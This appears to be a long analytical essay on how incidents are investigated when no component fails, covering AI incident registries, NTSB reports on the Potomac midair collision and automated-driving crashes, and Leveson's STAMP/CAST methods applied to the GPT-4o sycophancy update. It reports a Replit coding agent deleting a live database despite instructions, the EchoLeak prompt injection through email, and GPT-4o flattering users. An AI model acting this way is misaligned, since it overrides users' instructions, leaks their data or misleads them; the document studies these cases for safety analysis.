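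The requirement for a documented root cause probably skews the sample further. Engineers can usually explain a crash, but may never explain a slow decline during which every check passed. Suppose that broken components and harmful interactions each cause 100 incidents, and that engineers document the cause of 80 of the breakdowns but only 20 of the interactions. Interactions would then make up 20% of the sample, although they caused half of the incidents. The requirement also excludes incidents whose investigators looked for a broken part, found none and stopped. Paul and Nandy could not classify causes that nobody had written down, so their percentages describe only the problems that engineers managed to diagnose.

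### Mandatory fields for agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as browsers and code editors. The events were disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a source, a supporting quotation, and fields for the agent's role, its degree of autonomy, what its tools allowed it to do, how the event began and whether any safeguard held. If the source doesn't establish one of these facts, the curators enter "unknown".

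The registry's causal-role field separates 380 records in which the agent acted from 69 in which it was the target, 36 in which a person acted on its output, and two in which someone only drew a response from it. Another field separates attacks and attempted attacks from vulnerability reports, research demonstrations and what the curators call "safety failures", which had no attacker. The registry contains 92 safety failures, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. A developer who relied on those tests would not learn whether an agent deletes the wrong files when no one is attacking it.

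A "safety failure" in this sense need not involve a component failure. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. If those instructions were part of its specification, the agent failed. An agent that deleted another party's backup exactly as instructed would belong in the same class, because that event would have no attacker either. The registry also maps its records to a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation. One of these, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", fits the backup case better because it covers agents that use a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within their permissions, but its name still suggests that someone did something wrong.

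Mandatory fields can still lack information. The extent of the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records, and how safeguards performed is unknown from the sources in 390. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first curator's choices, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistics. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. The registry also excludes non-generative systems that rank people or decide eligibility, so it does not cover the hospital algorithm.

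### Tracing a chain of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for investigators who can obtain more than public reports. Its three groups of causes form a chain.

System factors are development choices that make an incident more likely. These choices concern the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the agent, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in the particular situation. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" for analysis only and do not assume that agents think as humans do.

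Several factors on the detailed list describe design flaws directly. One, listed under feedback, is an "undesirable proxy goal", such as training a chatbot to win users' approval when the aim is to help them. The hospital algorithm's cost target was the same kind of mistake, although the algorithm was not an agent. The list also includes conflicting instructions, as well as tools that the agent cannot monitor for errors.

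Their main example of a system factor resembles an interaction. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had "looked beneficial individually" but had this effect in combination. An investigator who examined the changes one at a time might have approved them all.

Ezell and colleagues criticise GMF for stopping too early. In one incident, a Korean chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities, and annotators gave it the label "distributional bias". With better information, an investigator might learn whether the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers during training had led to biased ratings. If the raters had followed those instructions correctly, the remedy would be to rewrite the instructions, which nobody could learn from the label.

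To make such findings possible, developers and the companies that deploy agents would have to report some information routinely and keep the rest for investigators:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | All inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, including prompts and reasoning traces, with times and identifiers |
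| System documents | Exact version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and evaluation records, and a log of changes to each version; in severe cases, access to the model and code |
| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions, instructions for use | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in 2025, shows why this evidence matters. A malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the email's hidden instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken these for the user's request or had recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. Logs and reasoning traces might settle the question, although a model's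 written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

Much of this evidence also disappears quickly. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. If a harm took years to notice, like the hospital algorithm's, such logs would already have been deleted.

The framework still doesn't account for harm without component failure, because its causal chain runs from the system and the context to a cognitive error, and from that error to the incident. Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as a flaw that stops the agent from performing its intended task, but the agent that deleted another agent's backup did perform its intended task. An investigator could record the conflict between the two sets of instructions as a contextual factor, but would have to leave the cognitive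 error blank or blame the agent for not checking something nobody had told it to check.

### When the field is called "failure"

This difficulty is greater in GMF. An annotator who fills in its field for a known technical failure accepts both that the system failed and that a technical failure contributed. If every component met its specification, the annotator must either leave the field blank or enter the nearest available label, and that label may lead engineers to repair something that works.

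Defenders of cause labels can reply that this is a fault in the list of categories, which can be extended. GMF lets annotators add new labels, so they could add "wrong target", "conflicting requirements" and "unworkable human role". They could also rename the field "contributing factors", much as Ezell and colleagues speak of factors. Pittaras and McGregor themselves planned to bring in specialists in human factors and governance. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) partly takes this approach. It finds that much earlier work concentrates on technical failures, and it instead classifies incidents by "sociotechnical failure modes", though that term still includes the word "failure".

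The reply is a good one as far as the categories are concerned. Carrying it out would also take little time, since annotating an incident takes about three to five minutes once suitable labels exist. One person could re-annotate all 188 GMF incidents in 9 to 16 hours. The older incidents would have to be included, because otherwise a new label would appear only on recent ones, and design flaws would seem to have suddenly become more common.

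Adding labels would not give annotators more evidence, however. To apply "wrong target", an annotator needs to know what the developers asked the system to do and what its users needed from it. News reports rarely include the requirements, and activity logs record only what the system did. Somebody has to obtain the requirements, question the people who wrote them and compare them with the system's purpose before an annotator can choose the right label.

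## The case for systemic investigation on the NTSB model

In US transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is responsible for tracing harms back to faulty requirements. This federal agency investigates every civil aviation accident and selected accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and waterways. Its investigators look for broken parts, but they also ask why designers, managers and regulators had arranged things so that an ordinary mistake, or no mistake at all, could kill people. Several proposals for an AI investigation body are modelled on the NTSB.

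Two NTSB reports from 2026 are a good test of systemic investigation. One covers a midair collision in which instrument errors within permitted limits helped put a helicopter in an airliner's path. The other covers two crashes in which drivers were letting their cars steer and brake.

### How the Board works

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 within the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975, so that it could criticise the department freely. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one political party. The Board doesn't write safety rules or approve designs for aircraft or cars, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend when a rule or design turns out to be dangerous.

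Investigators begin by gathering facts. They examine wreckage and recordings, interview witnesses, run tests and sometimes hold public hearings. The Board can subpoena evidence, and it publishes much of what it collects. Under the Board's "party system", investigators also invite organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend specialists who work under the Board's direction. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The parties can propose their own conclusions, but they don't take part in the Board's analysis or its vote.

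The party system gives investigators access to the people who know the equipment best, but some of those people work for organisations that may be at fault. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the Board, described this difficulty to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, which contains the Board's full analysis of the Washington accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, repeatedly failed to provide information the Board had requested, sometimes after agreeing to provide it. At the public hearing, FAA managers had to sit apart from their subordinates because of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

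The Board then votes on findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations. Findings are separate conclusions about what happened and why, including conclusions that something did *not* contribute. The probable cause is a short formal statement of what brought about the accident, often followed by contributing factors. Safety recommendations ask named organisations to make particular changes. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days, but neither it nor any other recipient has to carry them out.

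Federal law also keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A plaintiff can use the investigators' factual reports, such as flight recorder measurements, but not the Board's report or its statement of probable cause. Board members can therefore discuss a design flaw without deciding who should pay for it. The law gives witnesses only limited protection, since their statements may still appear in the public record.

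### How permitted errors added up over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter flying south along the Potomac River collided at about 278 ft with an American Airlines regional jet that was coming in to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The helicopter was following a published route with a ceiling of 200 ft. Its crew judged their height with barometric altimeters, which derive altitude from air pressure. The specifications for these instruments permit small errors from manufacture and wear, and further errors from the air flowing around the helicopter and down from its rotor. Errors that are each within their limits can add up to more than 100 ft. The mounts for external fuel tanks can cause extra error. The Army's manual gave no correction for it, and pilots could not catch it in the preflight check because the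 main rotor is not turning then.

Investigators could not measure the exact error of the altimeters in the accident helicopter, but they found no abnormal wear. Three other helicopters from the same battalion showed the same 100-ft discrepancy as the accident helicopter's flight recorder. The Board concluded that the crew probably saw an altitude about 100 ft too low. The altimeter would then have read roughly 178 ft at the moment of the collision, below the ceiling.

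At cruising height an error of 100 ft would hardly matter. But a helicopter at 200 ft over the river's eastern bank passed only about 75 ft below a jet approaching runway 33, and the gap shrank further out over the water. If the altimeter read 100 ft low, the remaining gap was

75 ft − 100 ft = −25 ft,

so a crew that held exactly 200 ft on its instruments could have been flying 25 ft above the jet's path. Army and FAA standards also let pilots stray up to 100 ft from their intended altitude. A pilot who aimed for 200 ft could therefore be at 400 ft with both the altimeter and the flying within limits.

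According to Homendy, neither the FAA nor the Army had noticed that the ceiling was incompatible with these tolerances. Available flight-tracking data showed that in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of 523 helicopter flights had exceeded the altitude limits on the stretch of the route that included the collision site. The data don't show how many of these exceedances came from altimeters and how many from pilots, but a limit that about half of these flights exceeded was not reliably keeping aircraft apart. The FAA told investigators that it had never designed the routes to separate helicopters from airplanes. Three Army pilots had assumed that the routes did separate them, and that they were safe as long as they stayed below the ceiling.

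The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, can issue a traffic advisory, which warns that another aircraft is near, or a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on that alone. No resolution advisory followed, because the system's designers had blocked these below 900 ft during descent to prevent needless alarms near airports. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that the system "functioned as designed". When investigators simulated a newer system that could issue resolution advisories down to 300 ft, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

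The last protection was the pilots' eyesight. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter crews avoid other traffic by sight, since the standard separation of 1.5 miles sideways or 500 ft vertically would have caused frequent delays. But an aircraft on a collision course barely moves in the other pilot's field of view, and at night it can disappear among city lights. In earlier research that modelled pilots in daylight, with aircraft closing at 120 knots and no alert, the chance of having spotted the other aircraft did not reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. The Board held that telling pilots to look harder could not overcome these limits.

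The collision therefore involved at least three of the four routes to harm without component failure. Permitted tolerances added up, the altitude rule for resolution advisories was wrong for this situation, and the pilots had a task that people cannot do reliably.

### What went wrong that night

People and equipment also failed in ordinary ways. Radio interference removed the word "circling" from the controller's first warning about the jet. The helicopter crew would have known from that word that the jet was going to turn across their route. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds during this message, and the crew did not hear the instruction.

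The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. FAA rules require crews to identify an aircraft before making this request, but the Board concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one from several points of light. Pilots and controllers had come to treat the exchange as routine. An Army instructor admitted sometimes answering before seeing the traffic if it was far away.

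One controller in the tower was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. About 90 seconds before the collision, that controller was responsible for 12 aircraft. When an automatic alert sounded, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but didn't issue the safety alert FAA procedures required. The tower's equipment had been giving so many false or unhelpful alerts that controllers may have taken them less seriously. The FAA could not show that it had done the annual route reviews its own rules required.

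Some of these were component failures, so the collision as a whole does not count as harm without component failure, although the altimeter problem on its own seems to. Even perfect altimeters might not have prevented the collision. A crew that saw its true altitude and descended to 200 ft would still have had less than 75 ft of separation, because the helicopter was some way out over the river.

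Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) describes many smaller issues that were "each perhaps benign on their own". That description fits the altimeter errors but not the route. Within six weeks of the accident, the NTSB had called the small distance between the route and the approach path "an intolerable risk to aviation safety". A group of controllers had already proposed moving or closing that part of the route after a near miss in the same area in 2013, but the FAA did not act. They also asked for the danger spots to be marked on pilots' charts, and the FAA answered that "hotspots" were for ground traffic.

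The Board's formal conclusion gives most weight to these decisions. The probable cause in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the routes or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots' eyesight. It then addresses the helicopter crew and the tower staff. It also includes the Army's failure to make pilots aware of the altimeter tolerances.

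The full set of 74 findings is even more useful for harms of this kind. The first 15 rule out possible causes such as unqualified crews, mechanical faults and bad weather. A later one is that the jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed but did not prevent the collision. Because of that finding, the NTSB recommended that the FAA study whether the newer system could issue warnings at lower altitudes.

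### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Board had applied the same method to automated driving several years earlier. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each change erased the record of her earlier positions that it needed to predict her path. Its developers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

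Once the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay to prevent unnecessary braking. The company had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

The operator was watching a video on a phone, against company rules, but the one-second delay worked as Uber intended. The Board's 2019 statement of probable cause began with the operator's failure to monitor the road. The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors and traced them to the company's inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

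### Two crashes with hands-free driving

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) investigates two collisions that happened eight days apart in early 2024. Unlike Uber's experimental car, the Ford Mustang Mach-Es in these crashes were cars that anyone could buy. They had BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel.

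In San Antonio, a Ford using BlueCruise at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway, and the Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped car at about 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45 mph. It pushed that car into a second one, and the drivers of those two cars died. Both crashes happened at night, and neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered away.

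BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control to keep a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed this function to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph, unless the sensors have previously registered them as moving. Ford did this to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking, because a sign or bridge can look like a stopped car at long range. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

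Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, could still have stopped or slowed the car, but it required high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to reach that confidence for a stopped vehicle at highway speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger braking.

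The US government had tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle only at speeds up to 25 mph, and European tests went up to about 50 mph. No federal standard applied to these cars. The Board wrote that their failure to respond was "not unexpected". However, Ford's manual said the braking system could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it warned of weaker performance at night. The braking worked as intended by Ford's account of the technology, but a buyer who treated the manual as the specification could reasonably say it had failed.

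The cars monitored their drivers with a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes and triggered a warning after five seconds of looking away from the road. Any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 ft each time the driver looked away.

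The San Antonio driver came closer to this pattern than Ford can have intended. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified the driver as attentive throughout. Over the last half-minute, the driver had looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, asks for a warning when short glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. That rule would probably have produced another warning, but the driver had already received two for longer glances and gone back to the screen each time.

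In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. Its camera captured what looked like a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators reproduced the phone's position in a similar car and found that the system recorded a driver looking at the phone as looking at the road.

Drivers could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The San Antonio driver had left it on, so this option did not cause that crash, but the Board still counted it as a design deficiency. Hands-free driving was possible at up to 80 mph, and the version that required hands on the wheel worked up to 113 mph. Another function could match the car's speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. It was evidently off in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph and even the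 most permissive setting would have held the car to 65 mph. At 45 mph, the driver would have had almost eight seconds to see the stopped cars, compared with about five at the actual speed.

The investigation also depended heavily on Ford. The company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the Board itself. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data from the automated systems. The BlueCruise module had recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash and only the last two seconds before the one in Philadelphia. In Philadelphia, a car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and the recording was too short for the Board to tell how long that car had blocked the driver's view.

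The Board issued six new recommendations. Three went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require partly automated cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record whether the automation was available and in use, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred |
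| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it |
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines on known limitations, on safety functions that should operate together, and on maximum speeds |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new cars |
| Ford | Require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use, and reduce excessive speeding through tighter tolerances |

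### Why the probable causes begin with the driver

These recommendations all concern design or regulation, but both statements of probable cause begin with the driver's failure to respond. The San Antonio statement lists the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, and the last contributing factor in the Philadelphia statement is Ford's failure to properly combine BlueCruise with its speed-limiting function. Neither statement mentions the weaknesses in driver monitoring or the option to turn off emergency braking, which the Board discusses at length elsewhere in the report. Anyone who compiled statistics from the opening words would count two driver errors, much as Leveson warns can happen when investigators describe accidents as chains of events.

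An account of these crashes would be incomplete if it left out either the drivers' conduct or the design. The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds on a lit, straight road, and another driver had just steered around it. The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. Ford's written instructions require owners to watch the road at all times, and both drivers failed to meet that requirement.

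The form of the probable cause statement also does not force the Board to start with the person closest to the accident, as the Washington case shows. Someone failed to spot a danger ahead in that case too, but the Board listed the decision to rely on human eyesight first. In the BlueCruise report, the Board lists the drivers first, even though it cites decades of research showing that people are bad at supervising automation for long periods. It also found driver inattention or distraction among the probable causes of every earlier crash it had investigated that involved this level of automation.

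The Board may have had stronger evidence in the Washington case than in the BlueCruise case. Half the helicopter flights had broken the altitude limit, and Homendy cites data showing that helicopters on two of the routes came within 500 ft of an airplane five to six times a month, so any other crew might have met the same danger. The Board had no comparable rate for BlueCruise. Ford had reported 35 crashes involving its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, and the Board believed that crashes of this kind were going unreported across the industry.

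The order of the causes therefore seems to depend partly on the Board's judgement and partly on the data it can get. People who use the Board's reports to count design flaws should code the findings and contributing factors as well as the opening of the probable cause statement. That takes longer, but the reports contain the information, which is seldom true of the news stories behind most AI incident records.

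### Recommendations that nobody has to carry out

The Board made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision, 33 of them to the FAA. In September 2026 it rated the agency's responses to 11 of those 33 "unacceptable", as Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. The most prominent concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. Homendy said it could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The Board had recommended such equipment for years. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA had answered an earlier recommendation about air tour operators by saying its existing requirements were adequate.

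The Board rates a response "unacceptable" when an agency refuses a recommendation, proposes an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long, so the rating alone does not show that the FAA refused. The FAA replied that it was reviewing helicopter routes in six major cities, had finished in four, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. Its administrator had said in July that the agency could proceed on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate had already passed one bill unanimously, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The House passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10, and Shepardson reports that in September victims' families were still asking Congress to act.

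Some recommendations do work quickly. On 11 March 2025, the Board urged the FAA to close the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use. Three days later, the FAA removed that stretch from the charts, and the Board rated this as exceeding its recommendation. Controllers had been proposing much the same change since 2013 without success. Like them, the Board could not compel the FAA to act, but it had a public investigation and a disaster that had drawn national attention.

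If the Board could issue binding orders, it would have to weigh safety against cost and airport capacity, as the FAA does now, and after the next accident it might have to investigate its own rules. The present arrangement keeps it independent but lets regulators delay for years, and those delays can weaken later investigations. In 2017, after a fatal crash involving a partly automated car in Florida, the Board asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to define the data that such cars should record and to require manufacturers to capture it. They had not done so when the two Fords crashed. In 2026 the Board judged their response unacceptable, closed the recommendations and replaced them with a new one.

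Even with full cooperation, the Board could examine only a small share of incidents in this much depth. The Washington investigation took a year and the BlueCruise investigations about two. By December 2025, Tesla alone had reported 2,439 crashes to NHTSA under the rules for partial automation.

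## The case for treating safety as a control problem: STAMP and CAST

The NTSB has to state a probable cause for every accident, and in the two Ford crashes it began with the drivers. Nancy Leveson argues that investigators who want to prevent the next accident should ask why the people and machines meant to keep the system safe did not do so, rather than look for a cause to put first. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) sets out her model for this purpose, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Two methods build on it. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find hazards before an accident, and investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) afterwards.

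### Why chains of events mislead

Most accident models describe a chain in which each event leads to the next. In one such chain, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts under pressure and the fragments injure someone. An engineer can break this chain at several points, for instance with thicker metal or a screen around the tank. Leveson accepts that such models work well when physical parts fail and the system is fairly simple.

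In other accidents, the investigator has to choose where the chain of events starts, because someone can always add an earlier event. An investigator looking for blame tends to stop at the first person who seems to deserve it. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. An investigator could start the chain with a maintenance worker who left out a metal disc while washing some pipes. But the company and its Indian subsidiary had already shut off refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff to save money. Each of these decisions left less room for error, though nobody had meant to make the plant dangerous. A similar but less harmful leak had occurred the year before, and Leveson argues that if the worker had fitted the disc, something else would have set off the disaster.

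Investigators also have to choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its pilot had asked to fly the approach named after the Rozo radio beacon, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven ways to explain how one led to the other. Among them are that the crew skipped a cross-check, that the printed chart labelled the beacon "R" while the computer needed "ROZO", that the computer did not show it had selected a distant beacon, and that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate names. Each of the seven explains the sequence, so an analyst with a single field to fill in could defend entering any of them.

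Engineers who see accidents as chains of failures often add backup parts so that one failure cannot lead to the next, but this can make matters worse. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, the control software worked perfectly, and every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, give an example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing and blocked the ferries until tow trucks could remove them.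 The device, the cars and the ferries had all worked as designed.

An engineer can find a machine's weight by weighing its parts and adding the results, because each part weighs the same on the scale as it does in the machine. This approach works for other properties only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, without feedback or indirect effects. The anti-theft device behaved differently at sea, so no test in a car park would have revealed the problem.

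If safety depends on interactions, somebody has to control them. Leveson therefore starts from safety constraints, the conditions a system must meet to avoid harm. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and a plant must not release toxic gas. Under STAMP, an accident happens when inadequate control allows the system to violate such a constraint. A broken part is one possible cause, but the constraint may also be missing or wrong, or the people responsible for it may lack the information they need.

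### The control loop

A controller is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions to keep a process within its constraints. It influences the process through control actions and receives feedback on the results. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's state and how the process will respond. In a person, this is often called a mental model.

An artificial pancreas for people with diabetes has all these elements. Its software is the controller, the release of insulin is the control action, and the patient's blood sugar is the process. A sensor provides the feedback. The process model is the software's estimate of how the blood sugar is changing. If that estimate is wrong, the software can calculate correctly and still choose a harmful dose.

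A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not provide it when the process needs it. The pump releases no insulin although blood sugar is high.
- The controller provides it when it does harm. The pump releases insulin although blood sugar is already low.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The dose comes long after the meal.
- The controller continues it for too long or stops too soon. The pump goes on releasing insulin after blood sugar has returned to normal.

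*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) lists what a controller needs to avoid such errors: a goal, actions that can affect the process, timely information about the process, and an understanding of how it behaves. The list makes it easier to judge whether a human role is workable. The doctors who were supposed to correct the hospital algorithm had a goal and the power to act, but lacked the information they needed.

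Missing feedback can also make people look careless. At the University of Graz in Austria, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. Leveson and Thomas report that the simulator's software was at fault. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. Retraining the pilots or buying stronger pedals would not have corrected the software.

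Controllers are themselves constrained by other controllers. A doctor sets limits for the artificial pancreas, the manufacturer designs its software and writes the instructions, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. Limits, instructions and approvals pass down this hierarchy, while measurements, complaints and incident reports pass up. The higher levels exist because the lower ones cannot enforce some constraints. If every airline chose its own timetable, too many flights might arrive in Chicago at 5 pm. No single airline could prevent that, so air traffic control has to. The higher levels also depend on reports from below, so a regulator that never hears about late insulin doses may keep approving the pump in good faith.

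An investigator can use these terms to describe all four routes to harm without component failure, and doesn't have to record a failure that did not happen. When a requirement is wrong, the people who wrote it often had a flawed process model, as when the hospital algorithm's developers treated cost as a measure of need. Tolerances add up dangerously when every part has its own limit but nobody controls the total, as with the altimeters over Washington. Correct actions conflict when two controllers act on the same process without knowing about each other. People can't do their task reliably when they lack feedback or time.

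### The steps of STPA and CAST

STPA has four steps, which analysts repeat as the design changes:

1. The analysts agree with the people affected on the losses they want to prevent. They decide which parts of the system to include and identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint: if the hazard is dangerously low blood sugar, the system must not let blood sugar fall that far.
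2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. They check every control action for the four ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. They work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why the process might not respond to a correct action. These explanations, called loss scenarios, include wrong process models, missing feedback and conflicting goals. The analysts then write safety requirements to prevent them.

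CAST starts from a loss that has already happened. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* of 2019 divides the work into five parts:

1. The investigators define the system, the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. They describe the events without assigning blame and list the questions these raise.
2. They draw the control structure that existed at the time.
3. For each controller, they establish what it did or did not do, what it knew, and why its actions seemed right at the time.
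4. They look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
5. They recommend improvements, give someone responsibility for each, and arrange to check whether these work.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) points out that STPA and CAST use the same kind of diagram, so a company that has already done an STPA can start a CAST investigation sooner. Investigators have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max crashes, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis.

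### A CAST analysis of the GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is a good AI case for CAST because OpenAI described its decisions in some detail. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Neither uses CAST, so an analyst has to infer the safety constraints and most of the process models.

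OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct, though neither account identifies anyone who came to harm. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

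An analyst might define the hazard as a state in which ChatGPT supports what users believe or want to do, regardless of merit. Three constraints would follow (all inferred). Training must not reward agreement at the expense of honesty. OpenAI must test each complete update for sycophancy before releasing it. When the tests leave serious doubt, somebody must have both the authority and a reason to stop the release.

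**The control structure.** At the top are the people who approve launches. They get feedback from four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations test the model on prepared sets of tasks.
- Expert testers talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations look mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and also cover answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- A/B tests give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users.

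Below them, developers decide what goes into an update. They also choose the reward signals, which score the model's answers during training, and how much each signal counts. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's answers influence users, whose reactions go back to the company. Neither account mentions a regulator or other outside body with a say in the launch, so the hierarchy appears to have no level above OpenAI.

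The update combined improvements in the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among other changes. OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately and then merges them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

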